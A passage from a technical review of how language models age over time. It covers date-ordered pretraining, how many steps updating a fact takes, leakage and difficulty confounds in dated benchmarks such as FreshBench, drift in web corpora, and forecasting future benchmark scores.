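If a shuffled model that cooled down on 2024 text matched the date-ordered checkpoint for 2024, developers could keep shuffling and change only the cool-down. If it stayed near chance on 2024, the gain would come from the long ordered run. This test would need only 30,000 new steps from a point in the existing shuffled run. Kyutai also offers versions of the date-ordered checkpoints for 2020 to 2024 without the cool-down, and testing those on KairosQA would show how much of the recent peak exists before the cool-down.

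Training a model on text from newest to oldest would check whether recent text is better regardless of order. If order matters, that model should do best on 2018. This test still could not separate the effect of order from the effect of source, because the mix of websites in Common Crawl changes from year to year. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) had the same problem when it compared random order with three orders based on linguistic difficulty, because sorting by difficulty also changed which sources the model saw at each stage.

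### How many steps an update takes

Date-ordered training may also make a model easier to update later. Zhao and Zhu taught finished models one changed fact at a time, such as a person's new employer, by training a small set of added weights on a single sentence. The table gives the median number of training steps before the new answer became more probable than any old one.

| Parameters | Dates in the training records | Date order | Shuffled | Steps saved |
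|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 million | No | 51 | 88 | 42% |
| 110 million | Yes | 53 | 73 | 27% |
| 350 million | No | 50 | 116 | 57% |
| 350 million | Yes | 55 | 90 | 39% |
| 682 million | No | 49 | 118 | 58% |
| 682 million | Yes | 54 | 87.5 | 38% |

The date-ordered models needed about 50 steps at every size, while larger shuffled models generally needed more steps than smaller ones. Adding a fact about a person absent from the training data took 29 to 37 steps after date-ordered training and 52 to 65 after shuffled training.

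Zhao and Zhu derive a formula for the number of steps N:

N ≈ D / (η A ‖g‖₁)

D, the gap to close, is the log probability of the old answer minus that of the new one. The gradient g measures how strongly each weight affects the loss on the new answer, and ‖g‖₁ is the sum of its absolute values. In its first step, the usual algorithm for such updates moves every weight by about η in the direction that lowers this loss, which narrows the gap by about η‖g‖₁. The constant A, fitted at 1.27, accounts for later steps narrowing the gap faster than the first.

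For the smallest models without dates, the gap was 1.27 times as large after date-ordered training as after shuffled training, but the gradient was 2.82 times as large. The formula therefore predicts that the date-ordered models need 1.27/2.82, or 45%, as many steps as the shuffled ones. They needed 58%, because shuffled models speed up more as the update proceeds. Across all 18 models, the correlation between predicted and measured steps was 0.91. The date-ordered models therefore update faster mainly because the same small change to their weights has a larger effect on the answer.

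They also combined the two orders in one small model, shuffling dated records from before 2021 and keeping later ones in date order with half of their dates removed. Of their training orders, only this one produced a model that answered both dated questions about the past and undated questions about the present well. Updating this model took 16 to 44% fewer steps than updating one trained on the same records fully shuffled.

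Gemma 2 was trained further on 5,324 real facts from KairosQA, with the older answers dated and shuffled and the recent ones undated and in date order. A model trained on the same records, all shuffled, needed 1.8 times as many steps per update. The date-ordered model's accuracy on past years rose from 40% to 99%, but only for facts included in the training. On other KairosQA facts, both models lost about a quarter of the past-year answers they had previously got right.

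## 2024–2026: Scoring models by the date of the test

KairosQA scores each year separately, which revealed a lag that a single average would have hidden. Most benchmarks report only the average. A model that correctly answers 90% of questions about 2018 and 50% of questions about 2024 averages 70%, the same as a model that answers 70% of both, but the second is the better choice for someone asking about last month.

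A model may do worse on newer questions because its knowledge is out of date. But it may also have seen the answers to the older questions in training, the newer questions may be harder, or the test text may come from a different mix of websites. A benchmark that measures aging has to separate these causes, and dates alone aren't enough to do that.

### Leaked answers and harder questions

Leaked answers cause the problem that economists call lookahead bias. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, describe many forms of such leakage and advise caution about claims that models match human forecasters. The usual check is to compare a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, showed that this check can mislead. They scored models by how much their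 forecasts improved on the forecasts people made at the time:

score = (c − Y)² − (P − Y)²

Here Y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, P is the probability the model gave, and c is the human forecasters' probability. Five leading models answered questions that were settled at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so no answer could have leaked. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older questions, probably because a model's training data is more informative about the period just after training ended than about later ones. In a simple before-and-after comparison, this effect looks the same as leakage.

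Zhang and Stadie propose two ways to tell general knowledge from memory of published answers. The first is to look for a sudden jump at the cutoff, which should indicate leakage because general knowledge should fade gradually around that date, while memory of answers stops there. The second is to subtract the change in another model that cannot have seen the answers, much as the 2021 time-stratified comparison used a control.

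They tested the jump method on two copies of a Qwen3.5 model, each trained further on 95 million tokens. The news-style documents stated how events had turned out in the first copy's text but not in the second's. At the pretend cutoff, the first copy's score dropped by 0.052 and the second's by 0.012. On LiveCodeBench, a set of dated programming problems, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each showed a significant drop only at their own cutoff among the dates tested.

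The way questions are written from the same source material can also affect whether a model appears to improve or decline after its cutoff. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) had an AI model write 1,643 questions from mathematics and physics papers that appeared between May 2023 and June 2025. Eight models scored an average of 2.2 points higher on questions from after their cutoffs. When the researchers instead blanked out terms in the abstracts of 400 of the papers, all three models they tested did worse after their cutoffs, by 0.7 to 2.3 points. They also had a model reword the LiveCodeBench problems without changing the solutions, and the clear decline seen in GPT-4 and GPT-4o disappeared.

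Some benchmarks try to correct for difficulty. ForecastBench, the source of Zhang and Stadie's questions, adjusts the squared error on each question, as *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes:

adjusted error = error − difficulty of the question + average difficulty

If scoring accounts for estimates of each question's difficulty, an error on a hard question counts for less, but few benchmarks have such estimates. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) includes 254 puzzles posted after the training cutoffs of six of its nine models. The paper warns that a lower score on these puzzles could result either from the models not having seen them or from a change in difficulty.

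### FreshBench

*Is Your LLM Outdated?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced FreshBench, a benchmark with two parts, fresh text and event prediction. The paper appeared at NAACL, a language-processing conference, in April 2025.

The first part measured how well models predicted dated text, in bits per character. This measure divides a model's total loss by the length of the text, so models with different tokenizers can be compared. On BBC news, models generally did worse on newer articles. On Wikipedia they hardly changed, but GPT-4o classified 98% of a sample of the Wikipedia text as historical. On scientific papers, models did much better from around March 2024, probably because scientists had begun to write more like chatbots. That made newer papers easier to predict, which would hide any aging of the models.

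The second part has 2,769 questions from Good Judgment Open, a forecasting website. One asks what Kamala Harris's favourability rating will be on 3 October 2024 and offers eight ranges to choose from. The researchers call it "nostalgia bias" when a model does better on older questions than on those from around its release, and "neophilia bias" when it does worse. Most of the significant differences they found showed nostalgia bias. Every model they list reached its highest accuracy on questions from before 2020.

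Part of the nostalgia bias comes from the researchers dividing questions by a model's release date instead of its training cutoff. The GPT-4 version released in November 2023 had training text up to April 2023, so it could only guess at questions from the seven months in between, which counted as "before release".

Zhu and colleagues also conclude that stronger models decline faster after release. The table shows some of their results. The last column gives each model's accuracy on the same questions, from July and August 2024.

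| Model | Before release | After release | Fall | July–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 0.66 | 0.42 | 36% | 0.43 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.63 | 0.35 | 44% | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o | 0.62 | 0.39 | 37% | 0.39 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 18% | 0.35 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.53 | 0.45 | 16% | 0.36 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.50 | 0.41 | 18% | 0.35 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.48 | 0.28 | 42% | 0.28 |
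| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.39 | 0.23 | 42% | 0.22 |

The claim that stronger models decline faster doesn't hold up well. Accuracy before release includes answers the model could remember. A stronger model probably remembers more of them, so its accuracy drops more when memory no longer helps. This drop happens once and doesn't show that accuracy declines faster afterwards. The November 2023 GPT-4 scored 0.45 in its first two months after release and 0.43 eight months later.

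The drops in score were also measured on different questions. The older models' figures average several months, while GPT-4o's covers only July and August 2024, when many models had some of their lowest scores. Even on the researchers' own figures, the scores of the small GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash fell by a larger share than those of the stronger models in their families.

The samples are also small. If the 2,769 questions were spread evenly over nine years, each two-month period would have about 50, and chance alone would commonly move a score by 7 points.

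A larger test, *Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2024), found a smoother decline. It used models to write 31,510 questions from daily news between 2020 and 2024. Average accuracy fell from 64.7% to 50.7% on true-or-false questions and from 58.3% to 51.7% on multiple choice. The two strongest models lost the most points on multiple choice. Between 2020 and 2024, GPT-4 fell from 70.6% to 51.6% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 76.9% to 61.8%, while the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 fell only from 47.9% to 43.3%. But Claude remained far ahead, and Gemma started much closer to the 25% expected from guessing. On true-or-false questions, the largest fall was for Mixtral 8x7B, one of the weaker models, which increasingly refused to answer.

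Dai and colleagues also gave the models the article that contained each answer. Accuracy rose to around 90%, but most models still did worse on later articles. The researchers attribute this decline to outdated internal representations. In the 2021 reading-comprehension test, however, being a year out of date made no difference, and Dai and colleagues had no control model trained on newer text. The later questions may have been harder, and the researchers also switched to newer models to write the questions in October 2024.

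### Drift in three web corpora

Changes in how web text is collected also affect tests that use it. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas et al., October 2026) measured these changes in FineWeb-Edu (2013–2025), DCLM-Baseline (2013–2022) and Nemotron-CC (2013–2024), which all come from Common Crawl.

Documents became longer and more compressible over the years. The mix of topics and parts of speech moved farther from the 2013 mix almost every year. Drift in document meaning within one corpus reached about the distance between DCLM and Nemotron in 2013, and about half the distance between FineWeb and DCLM.

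The jump in topics in 2017 coincided with the wider crawling that Common Crawl began that January. Coverage grew again after the March crawl, when Common Crawl ranked the sites found in the previous two crawls and added 390 million pages close to the home pages of the top 16 million. The resulting crawl had 2.94 billion addresses, 550 million of which were in no earlier crawl. A model might therefore score differently on text from 2016 and 2018 because the crawler had visited different sites.

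### One model for each year

To find out whether this drift affects models, Thomas and colleagues trained a separate 411-million-parameter model on each year of each corpus, using the same design and 8.2 billion tokens each time. They then tested each model on text from the other years.

Write L(s, t) for the loss of a model trained on year s and tested on year t. The excess loss is

ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

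Excess loss is a model's extra loss compared with a model trained on text from the test year. Suppose a model trained on 2015 text has a loss of 3.00 on 2015 text and 2.95 on 2020 text, while a model trained on 2020 text has a loss of 2.85 on the same 2020 text. The older model's loss is lower on the 2020 text because that text is easier to predict, but its excess loss there is 0.10. The 2021 comparison of a time-stratified model with a control used the same idea, but with one training cutoff at a time.

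In all three corpora, excess loss, measured against a model trained on the test year, grew smoothly with the distance between the training year and the test year. It was also larger when the test year came after the training year. A model trained on 2015 had more excess loss on 2020 than a model trained on 2020 had on 2015. One likely reason is that a crawl from 2020 still contains many older pages, while a crawl from 2015 can't contain anything from 2020.

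Excess loss controls for the difficulty of a year's text, but it doesn't separate changes in the language from changes in the crawl. If Common Crawl visited more shopping sites in one year, a model trained on an earlier year would have a higher excess loss on that year's text even if nobody's writing had changed. Pages that appear in several crawls may also make neighbouring years look more alike.

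### Predicting next year's score

Developers and users mostly want a benchmark to predict how well a model will do in the future, so Thomas and colleagues treat a benchmark score as a forecast. Averaging over all years gives an old test as much weight as a recent one.

Suppose a model's yearly scores on some task are 80, 78, 75, 71 and 68, and the next year's score is 66. Forecasting that score with the average of the first five, 74.4, gives an error of 8.4 points. Using the latest score, 68, gives an error of 2 points. A straight line fitted to the five scores predicts 65.1, an error of 0.9 points.

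The researchers checked this with 19 open models, from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, on 12 dated datasets. Six were versions of Qwen3 models with step-by-step reasoning switched on. The tasks included answering medical and financial questions, classifying patents, finding the legal case that a court had cited, and rating the severity of software flaws. The datasets ranged from about 4,000 to about 2 million examples.

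The older a score was, the worse it predicted the next one, and the largest errors grew the most. The table shows the average error in percentage points for several ways of predicting the next score. Exponential smoothing is a running average that gives recent scores more weight. Chronos-2 is a neural network trained to forecast many kinds of time series.

| Prediction | Error for the next year | Error for the next month |
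|---|---|---|
| Average of all earlier scores | 3.08 | 2.16 |
| Latest score | 2.00 | 1.74 |
| Straight line through earlier scores | 2.76 | 1.53 |
| Exponential smoothing | 2.09 | 1.37 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.94 | 1.34 |

For predicting the next year's score, the latest score had an error about a third lower than the average of all years, and Chronos-2 barely improved on the latest score. The straight line, which did best in the invented example, did much worse here because real scores seldom change so steadily. For predicting the next month's score, methods that combined several recent scores beat the latest score alone. A single month usually has fewer test examples than a year, so its score is noisier.

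On LiveCodeBench, the improvement was much larger than one point. Across 28 models, predictions of the next month's score were off by 15.5 points when based on the average of earlier months and by 8.5 when based on the latest month. Some of the models had been trained after the older problems came out, so leaked answers could have produced part of this difference. When the researchers used only months after each model's cutoff, for both the history and the predicted score, using the latest month instead of the average still reduced the error by 39%.

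### Scores that rise with the date

Thomas and colleagues also tested two recent OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, without web search. Both scored higher on later years in StreamingQA, which has questions about news from 2007 to 2020. On SCIDOCA, where the model reads a paragraph from a scientific paper and must identify the papers it cites, both scored lower on papers from later years, up to 2025.

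All the StreamingQA articles were published years before the models' training cutoff, so these results don't measure how the models' performance changes after it. The models may do better on later news because more text about it survives online. The decline on SCIDOCA may come partly from the task. The answer options for each paragraph are all the papers cited in the same article, so articles with longer reference lists are harder. The researchers didn't test either explanation.

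Forecasting a score doesn't require knowing why scores change. If citation-prediction scores have fallen for several years because reference lists have grown, next year's score will probably be low too, and the latest score is still the better guide. But the 12 datasets can't show how much of any change comes from outdated models. The excess-loss experiment is better evidence for that.

### Choosing between models

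Choosing a model by its average score over many years can also lead to the wrong choice. One of the 12 tasks is to sort scientific papers into subject categories by their titles. For each of the 11 years that the researchers tried to predict, Llama 3.1 70B had the best average over all earlier years, but Qwen3 32B with reasoning did best in 10 of the 11. Llama's average stayed high because it had been ahead on the oldest papers.

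Thomas and colleagues tested how well each method picked the best model from groups of different sizes. With yearly scores, using the latest score or Chronos-2 identified the best model more often than using the average of all years. Both also led to about half as many choices that scored more than two points below the best available model as the average did.

With monthly scores, Chronos-2 still helped, but choosing models by their latest score worked worse than choosing by their long-run average, even though the latest score had a lower prediction error. When a month's questions are unusually hard, all the models' scores fall. Tracking that fall makes the predictions more accurate but doesn't show which model is better. When the researchers removed the errors that all 19 models shared, the latest score's advantage over the long-run average shrank from 19.8% to 3.3%, while Chronos-2 kept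 an advantage of 23.3%.

### Choosing recent training text

The researchers then tested whether recent text is also better for training. They trained small models on either all FineWeb text up to a given year or only the last five years of it, and measured perplexity on the next year's text. The models trained on recent text usually did better on web pages and on PubMed, a database of medical papers. On arXiv papers, neither choice was clearly better.

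The result for web pages may be partly due to the crawler. The mix of sites in recent crawls is closer to that in next year's crawl, so a model trained on them has an advantage that a chatbot's users might not notice.

A recent test was a good guide to which training text to use. Choosing between the two models by their perplexity on the latest year's test gave the better one in 97% of cases. With a five-year-old test, this fell to 51% on web pages, about chance, but stayed stable on medical and scientific papers.

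Thomas and colleagues also continued the pretraining of these models on 1.6 million tokens of PubMed or arXiv text from a single year. Five-year-old text always did worse than current text. For PubMed, the newest year was best every time. For arXiv, it was best in only 12 of 18 cases, and choosing the year that did best on current papers avoided 87% of the loss from always choosing the newest. These experiments measured only perplexity on the following year, so they don't show how much of their older knowledge the models lost. The researchers recommend using less of the older text without dropping it entirely.

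The last test used labelled examples, which cost more to update. The researchers fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to identify the type of programming mistake behind a software flaw, using the same number of examples either from all earlier years or only from the most recent of those years. The most recent year's examples gave better results in all 20 combinations of four test years and five training-set sizes, by 2.63 points on average. This agrees with the earlier experiments on tweets and reviews, in which newer labels helped more reliably than newer raw text, but it covers only one task and one model.
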